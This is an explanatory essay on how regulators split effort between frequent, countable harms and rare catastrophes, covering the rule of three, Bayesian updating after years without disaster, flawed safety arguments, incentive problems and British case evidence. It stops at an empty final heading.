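# How regulators should divide their effort between routine and catastrophic risks

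## Which risks compete for a regulator's effort?

A regulator is a public body that holds firms and individuals to rules meant to protect other people from harm. Examples include workplace inspectorates, aviation authorities, nuclear safety commissions and bank supervisors, and several governments now have offices that examine advanced AI. Most of these bodies deal with two kinds of harm. Routine harms happen every week in small numbers, and staff can count them. Catastrophic harms may never happen during any current employee's career, but a single one could kill thousands of people or wreck an economy. Work on both kinds comes out of the same budget, so an inspector who spends a month on one has a month less for the other.

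Small harms are hard to compare with large ones. Dividing effort between them is harder still because an agency can find out, at least roughly, whether its work on frequent harms helps, but may never find out whether its work on rare harms does.

### What a regulator divides, and some terms

A regulator's most visible resource is inspectors' time, which it divides by deciding which sites to visit, how often and for how long. Enforcement takes up staff time in larger blocks, because one contested prosecution can occupy investigators and lawyers for a year or more. Research money pays for tests, models and studies of how things fail. Data systems (incident databases, reporting forms and the analysts who read them) cost money every year, whether or not they reveal a problem. Senior officials' attention doesn't appear in the accounts, but it is also limited, because they can follow only a few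 problems closely.

In *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design* (2020), Malcolm Sparrow, who spent ten years in the British police before teaching regulators at Harvard, complains that academics study the rules but largely neglect these practical choices. He also says that the data an agency gathers and the analyses it runs affect which risks its staff can see, and how quickly. A cut to the data budget can therefore send inspectors to the wrong places.

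A *routine risk* is a harm frequent enough that an agency can count its yearly total and compare one year with the next. Falls at work are an example. In Britain, 35 workers died after falling from a height in the year to March 2025, according to *Statistics* (2025), a bulletin from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator. The British Safety Council's *Britain records lowest ever annual worker fatalities, HSE statistics show* gives 31 for the following year. It also reports that deaths from workplace accidents of all kinds fell from 495 in 1981 to 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26.

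A *catastrophic risk* is a harm so rare that most years, or whole careers, pass without it, and so large that one occurrence outweighs many years of routine harm. The collapse of a dam above a town would be an example. Whether a harm is catastrophic depends on more than the number of deaths. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, do not class the 400,000 or so American deaths a year from smoking as a catastrophe, because the total comes from many isolated risks. A natural disaster that killed 400,000 people would be a monumental catastrophe.

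*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. If a bicycle worth £600 has a 1 in 20 chance of being stolen this year, the owner's expected loss is £30, although the owner will actually lose either £600 or nothing.

*Outcome feedback* is information about whether a regulator's action worked, drawn from harms that happen or stop happening. In the early 1990s, American emergency departments saw roughly 25,000 injuries a year involving baby-walkers, wheeled frames in which infants can fall down stairs. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could not justify a ban, so it worked on a revised voluntary standard that made the walkers harder to tip over the edge of a step. By 2005 there were 2,600 injuries a year, as Sparrow recounts in *The Character of Harms* (2008). The decline does not prove that the standard worked, since parents may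 also have bought fewer walkers. But the Commission could track the injuries, and it would have noticed within a few years if they had not declined.

Regulators do not always get this kind of feedback, even on frequent harms. HSE recorded 2,146 deaths in 2024 from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by past exposure to asbestos. The exposures happened decades earlier, so regulators cannot use a year's deaths to judge that year's inspections.

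*Routine enforcement* means inspecting regularly, handling complaints and punishing rule violations. For example, a hygiene officer visits restaurant kitchens on a schedule, follows up a customer's complaint and fines an owner who leaves meat out of the fridge.

A *precursor* is an event or condition that is part of a path to disaster but stops short of it. Sparrow reports that analysts in the Netherlands found that a train had first passed a red signal in nearly every train collision or derailment, and that the Dutch authorities and railway companies set out together to reduce how often this happened. A *near-miss* is a precursor event in which a remaining safeguard, or luck, averted the disaster. It is a near-miss if a train runs through a red signal and the automatic brake stops it fifty metres short of another train. A worn brake on a parked train is only a precursor, because nothing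 has happened yet.

### Two hazards with the same expected loss

In a made-up example, an agency has two hazards to control. Hazard R, the routine one, kills about 50 people every year in separate accidents. Hazard C, the catastrophic one, has a 1 in 200 chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected loss from each is 50 deaths a year (for C, 1/200 × 10,000).

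Over an official's 30-year career, R kills about 1,500 people, some of them every year. If each year's chance is independent of the last, the probability that C never occurs in that time is (199/200)³⁰, or about 86%. There is a 13% chance that it occurs once and about a 1% chance that it occurs more than once. C's expected toll over the career is also 1,500 deaths, but its actual toll will be either zero or at least 10,000.

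The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the usual formula, "risk is probability times consequence", misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely mishap, which they thought were clearly different. They proposed that an analyst list the possible scenarios and answer three questions about each: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? They defined the risk as the whole list of answers, so the expected loss is only the list's average. For R, the list has one line, about 50 deaths and near certainty. For C, it has two lines, and the average isn't close to either.

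Jackson and Kunreuther (1981), in *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, used the case of nuclear power to argue that people disagree strongly about policies with the same expected loss. Those who dislike risk prefer the policy with the smaller chance of a very large accident, and large parts of the public may even accept a higher expected loss in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe. Since everybody near the plant has to live with the same risk, the agency must override somebody's preference, and Jackson and Kunreuther saw no analytical way to choose whose.

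All this is correct, but it does not rank R and C. Someone who thinks a death is equally bad however it comes will pay the same to remove either hazard, while someone who thinks losing a whole town is worse than losing as many people one at a time will pay more to remove C. Expected loss is still a useful starting point, and setting it equal for R and C makes it easier to see the difference in what the agency can learn. If the agency halved the deaths from R, it would notice within a few years. If it halved the probability of C, it would most likely see thirty years with no deaths from C, the same result it would most likely see if it did nothing.

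### What "risk-based" regulation settles

The standard advice to an agency that has to choose is to be "risk-based", which means allocating effort according to assessed risk rather than evenly or in response to complaints. Beyond that, people use the term differently. Sparrow writes that many regulators mean a scoring system, in which the agency ranks firms by riskiness and inspects the highest-ranked ones, instead of inspecting in rotation or at random. Some people mean inspections tailored to known problem areas. Some in industry hope for fewer visits about trivial breaches, and some regulators, especially in Europe, mean that firms should do more of the work of finding and controlling risks. According to ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, Sparrow's own version of the core idea is that an agency should act on particular harms and not assume that its existing programmes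 will deal with them all.

An agency can use a ranked list to decide which site to visit next, but not whether to fund more visits or more research. And if the list's scores are based on past violations and accidents, analysts have little evidence for scoring a hazard that has never caused an accident.

Cary Coglianese, who directs a programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* what an agency takes on with the label. It undertakes to analyse probabilities and harms carefully and to use the results. It does not undertake to follow any particular rule for choosing among risks, because such a rule is a matter of policy and no risk assessment can supply it. He thinks "risk-informed" the better word for this reason. His illustration is a set of four made-up options, of which the regulator may pick only one:

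| Size of the hazard | Probability | Expected loss avoided | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| $80 | 0.3 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| $60 | 0.5 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| $40 | 0.7 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

Regulators can all be risk-based and still choose different options. One who targets the biggest hazard picks the $100 option, one who targets the biggest expected loss picks the $60 option, and one who wants the largest net benefit picks the $40 option. A fourth, whose rule is never to make things worse, would refuse the $100 and $80 options because each costs more than it saves, but would accept either of the others.

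The same rules give different results for hazards R and C. A regulator that targets the biggest hazard puts all its effort into C, while one that targets the biggest expected loss finds the two tied. To apply the net-benefit rule, a regulator needs to know how many deaths an extra inspector or study would prevent, which the example has not yet specified. Coglianese adds in The Regulatory Review that an efficient mix might well exclude some large hazards if their probability is extremely low or the cost of managing them is disproportionate. An agency could therefore ignore C altogether and still truthfully call itself risk-based.

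He also assumes that the figures are highly certain, to keep the illustration simple. Regulators of catastrophes seldom have that certainty. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that a society has little or no experience of any one type of catastrophe because the probabilities are small.

### Catastrophic harms as a category of their own

Sparrow treats catastrophes separately from the risks on the ranked list. In *The Character of Harms* he identifies several special categories of harm, including invisible harms, catastrophic harms, and harms caused by conscious opponents such as smugglers, hackers and terrorists, who study the controls and work around them. In a recorded talk about the book, his examples of catastrophic harms are nuclear terrorism and a direct hit on New Orleans by a category four hurricane. The officials responsible for preventing or preparing for such events have to account for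 their performance even though the number of events, year after year, is typically what Sparrow calls "zero zero, zero". They therefore have to define, divide up and carry out all their work in terms of the precursors to a catastrophe.

This changes what an agency counts. The officials in charge of a city's flood walls can report how many weak sections they found, how many they repaired and how many pumps failed a test, but not how many floods they prevented this year. These figures change from month to month, so managers can set targets for them and inspectors can see results.

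The substitution works only if reducing precursors also reduces disasters. The Dutch had good grounds to believe this about trains passing red signals, because they could examine past crashes and see how each had begun. An agency with no past crashes to examine must infer the link from engineering or imagine it. In *Lessons from the financial 'accident'* (2009), a column for an aviation safety magazine, Sparrow writes that as regulators deal with the obvious causes, they have to work on precursors, and then on precursors to the precursors, further and further from the disaster. He says this work is much easier to name than to organise, measure or master.

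### Rare, hidden and new

People often run rarity together with two other properties that also leave a regulator in the dark.

Some common risks are hard to see. People who commit fraud hide it, and Sparrow (2010) observes in *Invisible harms* that the best schemes, from the perpetrator's point of view, are never discovered. Domestic violence goes unreported because victims and witnesses are unwilling or unable to speak, and bribery goes unreported because both sides agreed to it. In each case the authorities see only part of the problem and don't know how large the rest is, but they can learn more by spending money. An agency that suspects fraud in a benefit scheme, for example, can investigate a thousand randomly chosen claims and estimate the rate. Sampling doesn't work this way for a rare catastrophic risk, because in most years there are no cases to find.

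The other is newness. Rental scooters were a new hazard when they first appeared on city streets, but they soon became a frequent one, and hospitals could start counting the injuries in the first summer. A hurricane over New Orleans is rare but familiar. Rarity and newness do tend to go together in well-regulated industries. Sparrow explains that investigators find the causes of each disaster and regulators close them off, so the next one has to be of a different kind. After the American savings and loan crisis, he says, regulators learned how to prevent another one. His claim that in mature regimes *all* catastrophic failures are novel seems too strong, and his own hurricane example is hard to reconcile with it.

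The difference affects what evidence a regulator can get. Analysts can gather records of a rare but familiar hazard from other countries and other centuries, but they may have none for a new one. Rob Warner, an adviser at New Zealand's maritime regulator, argues in *Recognising, Responding, Readying* (2025) that risk-based methods remain essential where past patterns hold, but can hide what matters once the future stops resembling the past. The legal scholar Daniel Farber also separates the two properties, using runaway AI as his example of an unprecedented event and a global pandemic from a novel virus as his example of an extremely rare one. Both kinds of event can leave analysts in *deep uncertainty*, with no well-supported probability for the outcomes that matter. Hazard C is easier than either because rarity is its only difficulty. Nobody could overlook 10,000 deaths, and the example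 includes the probability of 1 in 200.

Even so, the agency in charge of R and C must decide how much effort to give each hazard, and how much of that effort should go to finding out (research, data, the study of precursors) rather than acting (inspections, penalties, repairs). The second decision is minor for R, because an agency that acts on R can get next year's count with almost no extra effort. For C, it can inspect for thirty years and learn very little from the outcomes, so finding out whether the inspections help takes separate effort.

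## What can a regulator learn from years without a disaster?

Suppose the agency in charge of hazards R and C doesn't know that C's rate is 1 in 200 a year. It has only its own records, which cover thirty years without a disaster. Those records are weak evidence that C is under control. The chance of thirty years without a disaster is 86% at a rate of 1 in 200, and it would still be 55% at 1 in 50, four times the actual rate.

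### The rule of three

A statistician would ask how high C's rate could be before thirty quiet years became surprising. If the yearly probability of a disaster is p, and each year is independent of the others, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate that fits the record is therefore the p at which

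(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*: after n years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly probability is about 3/n.

After thirty quiet years, the bound is 3/30, or 1 in 10. The agency can rule out C happening more than about once a decade, but probably nobody believed it was that frequent. Ruling out rates above 1 in 200 would take about 600 quiet years.

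Doctors use the same rule, but it gives them tighter bounds because they count patients instead of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that stops using heart monitors for low-risk patients and sees no cardiac arrests in six months and 100 admissions. The rule puts the upper bound at 3%, which is not very reassuring. But at the same pace the hospital will have 1,000 admissions within five years, and if there are still no cardiac arrests, the bound will drop to 0.3%.

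Regulators can sometimes gather evidence faster too. Sixty similar dams that stand for ten years provide 600 dam-years, although that total is misleading if they all share a hidden flaw. Laboratories can run thousands of trials in a week. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that 29 trials without a failure bound the failure rate below 1 in 10, 299 bound it below 1 in 100, and 2,995 bound it below 1 in 1,000. These bounds hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the tests are.

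### How far quiet years should shift a belief

The rule of three gives only an upper limit on C's rate. A regulator who already has some idea of the rate, perhaps from engineering studies, can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the quiet years should change her mind. She starts with the odds she gave one hypothesis against another beforehand, and multiplies them by the ratio of the probability of those quiet years under the first hypothesis to their probability under the second.

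Suppose one group of engineers puts C's rate at 1 in 200 a year, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and the regulator thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. Ten years then pass without a disaster. The probability of that was 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, at the lower rate and 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, at the higher rate. The ratio is 1.04, so the ten years shift the odds by only about 4%, and her confidence in the lower rate rises from 50% to 51%. After thirty years without a disaster, it is 53%. She would need about 750 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower rate.

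A disaster is five times as likely in any year at the higher rate as at the lower one, so a single disaster would multiply the regulator's odds in favor of the higher rate by five. It would take roughly 400 years without a disaster to shift the odds as far in the other direction.

With so little evidence, the regulator's estimate depends mostly on her starting assumption, even if she chooses one that looks neutral. Laplace proposed treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After thirty years without a disaster, his method gives a 1 in 32 chance of one next year. Another standard "neutral" assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 1 in 62. If C would kill 10,000 people, the expected losses are about 313 and 161 deaths a year. If she is cautious and uses the rule-of-three bound of 1 in 10 as her estimate, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year, twenty times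 that from R. The agency may then move most of its inspectors to C with almost no evidence of how likely a disaster is.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues generally against this kind of caution. It recommends being candid instead of conservative, which means putting all the available information into the starting belief and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation. For example, drug regulators' guidance calls for the rule of three when a side effect turns up only after a drug is on sale, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* this can make some effects look more common than they are. A candid regulator might start with a belief equivalent to having seen one disaster in 200 years. After thirty years without a disaster, she would move to one in 230, and C's expected loss would fall from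 50 deaths a year to about 43. Nearly all of that estimate still comes from her starting information.

Treating "never seen" as "never" can be just as harmful. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. The test had given no false positives in 13,000 cases. If its false-positive rate really is zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition. But if the rate is 1 in 13,000, which that record can't rule out, only 4.9% of people who test positive have it.

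### What the agency can learn about hazard R

Suppose the agency changes its inspections and deaths from R fall from 50 a year to 40. The number of accidental deaths varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected total. Over four years on each side of the change, the agency would expect about 200 deaths before and 160 after. The difference is 40, and its typical chance variation is √(200 + 160), or 19. Statisticians usually want a difference of about twice the chance variation, so the improvement becomes detectable after about four years. But the actual counts will scatter around 200 and 160, so the agency has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it by then. With seven years on each side, the chance is about four in five.

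For C, the same proportional improvement would lower the rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 250. Disasters of type C are 10,000 times rarer than deaths from R, so the comparison takes 10,000 times as long. The agency would need 40,000 years of records from before the change and 40,000 from after it.

### Quiet years from an older system

Even a long safety record can mislead a regulator, because the hazard changes while the record accumulates. An LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* reports 51 fatal accidents to commercial aeroplanes in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean over 7,000 fatal crashes a year. In 2016, scheduled airlines in the United States completed their sixth year in a row without a fatality. An analyst who averaged over the whole history of flight would badly overstate the present danger. Past records can also understate the danger.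 If a chemical plant doubles its output and replaces its control software, decades of safe operation before the change are poor evidence of its safety afterwards.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends two checks when a study finds no harm: how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The agency easily passes the first check with C, but it may fail the second. If engineers rebuilt the hazardous sites ten years ago, the agency has ten relevant years instead of thirty, and the upper bound rises from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 4. (The second figure uses the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for so short a record.) The agency's own improvements also shorten the relevant record, because each important new safeguard creates a slightly different system and the count of quiet years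 restarts at zero.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

An agency with too short a record often turns to a calculation. Engineers list the ways in which a system could fail, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. The results can be tiny, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody should take a tiny result at face value. An expert who calculates a probability of disaster has assumed that the argument behind it is sound. A regulator needs the probability without that assumption. Write X for "the disaster happens", A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed". Then

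P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose an expert's report puts the probability at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. That is a thousand times the expert's figure, which hardly affects the answer any more.

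Ord and colleagues thought that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw was, if anything, optimistic. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper faced as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also divided errors by source. Some are mistakes in calculation. Hospital staff, for example, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In other cases the model leaves something out. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Sometimes the underlying theory is inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

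Aviation regulators have met the same problem. In 1989 a United Airlines jet lost all its hydraulic power and crashed in Iowa. The pilots' association later argued that even a one-in-a-billion chance of every hydraulic pump and backup failing would be irrelevant if something else drained the fluid. Two earlier incidents had drained all but one of an aircraft's hydraulic lines, and in 1985 a Japan Air Lines jumbo jet had lost all its hydraulic systems and crashed, killing almost everyone on board.

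A flaw in an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but if the calculated figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Their correction hardly matters for hazard C because its calculated figure, 1 in 200, is far less extreme. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this figure rests on a flawed argument, and the true rate would then be as high as 1 in 10, the overall probability rises from 0.50% to 0.51%.

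The hardest number to supply is P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared could destroy the Earth. Suppose 6.5 billion lives were at stake, society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Then P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the official safety report should not settle the question. The lack of such an argument is a fair reason to ask for more work, but it is not evidence that the figure is above 0.15%.

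Their own account of an earlier American accelerator, the RHIC, supports both sides. Physicists had used an argument with about thirty steps to estimate that the risk of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one. The wider safety case was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, that nobody would have survived to observe anything else. After correcting the mistake, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. An argument can therefore be flawed without the danger being real, so a regulator who uses the formula should try to estimate both the chance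 of a flaw and the chance of disaster if there is one.

Agencies can reduce the chance of a flaw in a safety argument, but not to zero. A second argument that relies on different assumptions helps, because both would have to fail. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation and having a team of critics argue that the danger is real. If the model also predicts how often smaller accidents happen, they suggest comparing those predictions with the record, a check that suits regulators especially well.

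### Near-histories and imagined histories

Organisations often have to draw lessons from too few events for any of these statistics. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how they do it. One method is to learn more from each event. Air accident investigators, for example, spend months on a single crash and record the decisions, conditions and equipment involved, most of which would have been worth studying even if the aircraft had landed safely. Organisations also simulate experience they haven't had. They study near-histories, which are events that almost happened, and construct hypothetical histories, in which people work out what would have followed if a valve had stuck or a storm had turned north.

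Near-misses and imagined histories both give an agency more to study than its list of disasters, and analysts can even use near-misses to estimate a disaster's probability. But people can disagree about the lessons. When an automatic brake stops a train fifty metres short of another, one manager may conclude that the railway nearly had a crash, and another that its brakes work. Imagined histories are even easier to fit to a preferred lesson, because their writers choose which safeguards fail.

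March and colleagues assess such lessons by two standards. A lesson is reliable if people in the organisation agree on it, and valid if it is correct. A lesson can meet one standard without meeting the other. A safety department may agree on a wrong explanation of an incident and put it in the training manual, while a dissenter with the right explanation persuades nobody. In ordinary work, later results would eventually expose the mistake, but for a rare disaster there may be none within anyone's career. March and colleagues admit that the methods they observed do not guarantee agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even the organisation's survival.

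*“Free lessons” in aviation safety* (2004) argues that as airlines have fewer accidents, they depend more on learning from incidents that could have become accidents, but their good record makes people less inclined to take those incidents seriously.

### When the lessons of the last disaster run out

Sparrow claims that catastrophes in mature regimes are always novel, which would limit what regulators can learn from even the best investigations. Once regulators have dealt with every major cause they know about, the remaining risks are hard to imagine and often come from complex interactions among several systems. He asks how different the next disaster has to be before the lessons of the last one look too narrow. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, firms sold credit default swaps, a form of insurance against borrowers failing to repay, without recognising that many of the loans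 would go bad together under economic strain. The insurer AIG nearly collapsed as a result. Earlier years with few defaults could not have shown how the loans would perform under that strain.

Sparrow's account assumes that people keep the lessons they have learned, but they often don't. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, suspects that every disaster inquiry has recommended ways to prevent a similar disaster, yet similar disasters still happen. He cites the safety writer Trevor Kletz, who held that organisations have no memory. So some catastrophes, even in mature industries, repeat earlier ones because a safeguard lapsed.

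Familiar and novel disasters call for different work. For a disaster that has happened before, an inspector can use a list to check whether firms still maintain the safeguards that the last inquiry recommended. Such a list doesn't cover a novel disaster, and Sparrow thinks that finding its early stages takes systematic and extensive use of the imagination. Aviation has built safety management systems for this task, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards inside each airline.

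## Why do agencies neglect rare disasters, and when do they overreact to them?

An agency learns very little about hazard C from thirty years without a disaster, but it still has to set a budget for C every year. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives compared to predictable ones*, argue that the budget will usually be too small. A *statistical life* is one that a decision puts at risk without anybody knowing whose it is, unlike the life of a trapped miner whose name is known. Ethicists had already compared the care people take over named and statistical lives. Lipsitch and colleagues divided statistical lives further, by whether an agency can forecast the yearly number of deaths fairly accurately, as it can for hazard R but not for C. They argue that people usually take more care to prevent predictable deaths than unpredictable ones,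 even when the expected number is the same.

### Why unlikely deaths get less protection

Part of their explanation is that common ways of estimating a low probability tend to give too low an answer. The most obvious way is to divide the number of past disasters by the number of years on record. If a hundred countries each had thirty years of records and their own hazard C, with a true rate of 1 disaster in 200 years, about 86 would have had no disaster and would estimate a rate of zero. About 13 would have had one and would estimate 1 in 30, nearly seven times the true rate. The average of all the estimates would be roughly right, but no single country would be close. Most would see no reason to spend anything on C, while a few would believe that it kills more than 300 people a year.

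Lipsitch and colleagues also argue that people who know the true probability of a disaster can still have rational incentives to act as if it were lower. They link these incentives to limited liability, competition and the tragedy of the commons.

Under limited liability, a firm's owners can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a firm worth $100 million runs a plant with a 1 in 200 chance each year of an accident that would cost $10 billion. The expected loss to society is $50 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $500,000, because other people bear the rest after the firm goes bankrupt. The owners would lose money by spending $1 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger. If the plant instead did $50 million of damage every year and the firm had to pay for it, the firm would be bankrupt in two years, so the owners would buy the safeguard.

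Competition makes this worse. A firm without the safeguard can undercut a careful rival every year, and it has an 86% chance of going thirty years without an accident, by which time the rival may have lost all its customers. Firms that share one danger face a tragedy of the commons, because each keeps everything it saves by cutting its own safeguards while the extra risk falls on all of them.

Lipsitch and colleagues point out that some of these factors also affect governments, institutions and individuals. An agency director who stays for five years has a 97.5% chance of leaving before C occurs, even if she spends nothing on it. If she cuts the budget for R, the extra deaths may appear in the statistics while she is still there to answer for them.

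Benoît and Dubra (2007) agree that poor prevention often results from rational calculation, and that elected officials have an incentive to underinvest in preventing some disasters, especially relatively unlikely ones. They add that redundancy can make people less careful. If two engineers have to check the same valve, each may check it less thoroughly because the other will probably catch a mistake. A regulator who requires a second safeguard therefore can't assume that people will maintain the first one as carefully as before.

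### Whether a likely death should count for more

Lipsitch and colleagues find no ethical reason to treat unpredictable statistical lives differently from predictable ones. They also observe that deaths which one decision-maker can't predict may become predictable for society as a whole. If a government had 200 agencies, each with an independent hazard C, it should expect about one disaster and 10,000 deaths in an average year. Each agency would be right to think that its own disaster probably won't happen this year, but the government couldn't budget as if none would happen. A summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Cotton-Barratt worked, describes the underprotection of unpredictable lives as a market failure that may call for changes in regulation or other social policies.

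Some philosophers would object that an agency can't simply add up harms to different people and should ask who could complain about its decision. If it neglects R, about 50 people will almost certainly die, and each of them has about as strong a complaint as anyone could have. If it neglects C, there is a 199 in 200 chance that nobody will have any complaint except that they were exposed to a small risk. On this view, the agency has a stronger reason to prevent the near-certain deaths, even though the expected number of deaths is the same for both risks.

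This objection seems much less convincing when we consider the people at risk before anything has happened. Suppose a million people are equally exposed to both hazards. R gives each of them a 50 in a million chance of dying this year, and so does C (1/200 × 10,000/1,000,000). None of them has a selfish reason to want R removed rather than C. The objection is still somewhat convincing when R falls on a small group such as roofers, because each of them faces a far higher risk than C imposes on anyone.

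A more serious practical difficulty is that the expected toll of routine risks comes from counting deaths, while the expected toll of catastrophic risks is someone's estimate. An agency that gives the two figures equal weight will reward whoever produces the most alarming estimate. The agency therefore has good reason to examine the estimate closely, but not to treat deaths in a catastrophe as less important.

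### How measurement draws effort away

Even if an agency's leaders care about catastrophic risks, their staff may do little about them. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several things and can measure some of them better than others. The paper aims to explain, among other things, why employers pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

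In a simple version of their model, the worker spends effort t₁ on a task the employer can measure and t₂ on one it can't. She finds both equally tiring, so her personal cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Her pay, leaving out errors of measurement, is

pay = a + b × t₁

where a is a fixed wage and b is the reward for each unit of measured work. An extra hour on the measured task earns her b, and an extra hour on the other earns nothing. Since the hours cost her the same, any b above zero leads her to put all her effort into the measured task. She will divide her time only if both tasks pay equally at the margin, and because the employer can't pay for t₂, that means b must be zero. An employer who needs both tasks done is therefore better off with a fixed wage. (The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a reward for results.) Teachers are the usual example: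 if a school pays them by test scores, they will spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

Suppose the government judges an agency by inspections completed and fines collected. An inspector who works 200 days a year can make 100 routine visits of two days each. She suspects that the relief valves at a chemical plant are too small for its new rate of production, but a proper study would take 40 days. If she does the study, she will report only 81 visits. If the valves comply with the letter of the rules, the study won't lead to a fine either. She may have prevented an explosion, but nobody will be able to prove it, and a colleague with 100 visits will look more productive. The more closely managers tie promotion to the number of visits, the more the study will hurt her chances of being promoted.

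Few agencies pay inspectors by the visit, and many inspectors take pride in work that nobody counts, so the real effect is probably weaker than the all-or-nothing shift in the model. The model also assumes that time spent on one task is taken from the other. If inspectors can spot undersized valves only by making routine visits, rewarding visits may reduce both hazards.

### What drives regulators' priorities

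*Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) combines published research with about ten years of interviews, mostly with British regulators. Baldwin and Black, legal scholars at the London School of Economics, concluded that three sets of factors shape what a regulator works on: how its staff think about risk, the practical limits on its operations, and its need to keep its reputation with politicians and the public.

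One practical limit is that environmental regulators in Britain and Ireland depend partly on licence fees. Inspectors told Baldwin and Black that firms want to see they are getting their money's worth. Staff therefore spend their time on individual sites, and the agencies find it harder to work on industry-wide dangers. Riskier firms also pay higher fees, so agencies have a reason not to lower any firm's risk rating.

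The Scottish Environmental Protection Agency tried to escape such pressures by choosing a few important problems to concentrate on, as Sparrow recommends. Its managers gathered evidence because they didn't want to end up with the "pet projects of the loudest shouters". But senior staff still spread the chosen projects across the organisation to avoid seeming to favour anyone.

Baldwin and Black base their claim that frequent small harms draw regulators' attention away from rare disasters on official inquiries, not their interviews. Inquiries into mining and chemical disasters found that health and safety inspectors tended to concentrate on slips and trips instead of explosions. Before the Royal Bank of Scotland failed in 2008, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, was busy with the mis-selling of products to consumers and the aftermath of an insurer's collapse.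 It considered a bank failure unlikely and gave the possibility little time.

These cases fit the multitask model well, but inquiries are a biased sample. Investigators start from a disaster and look for what people neglected beforehand. Nobody holds an inquiry into an agency that neglected the risk of an explosion but never had one, or into an agency that let falls increase while it prepared for an explosion that never happened.

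Agencies sometimes neglect a danger because the law doesn't make them responsible for it. After a petrol depot exploded at Buncefield in England in 2005, investigators found that no planning or regulatory body had considered the danger an explosion posed to people living nearby, because none had that job. American officials knew before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster of 2010 that new offshore drilling technologies carried serious environmental risks, but they had no rules that let them act, so in practice they didn't treat the risks as theirs. In finance, regulators before 2008 missed the danger in the connections between banks, partly because they generally believed they could keep the system safe by watching each bank separately.

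Concern for its reputation can lead an agency to neglect rare disasters or to overreact to them. The Irish Environmental Protection Agency treats smells as a priority because they generate so many complaints, and people rarely complain about a disaster that hasn't happened. But Baldwin and Black report that agencies often classify anything that could affect large numbers of people as high-risk, even if it is improbable. An agency may therefore give catastrophic risks higher official ratings while its inspectors spend their time on routine ones.

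### What voters reward

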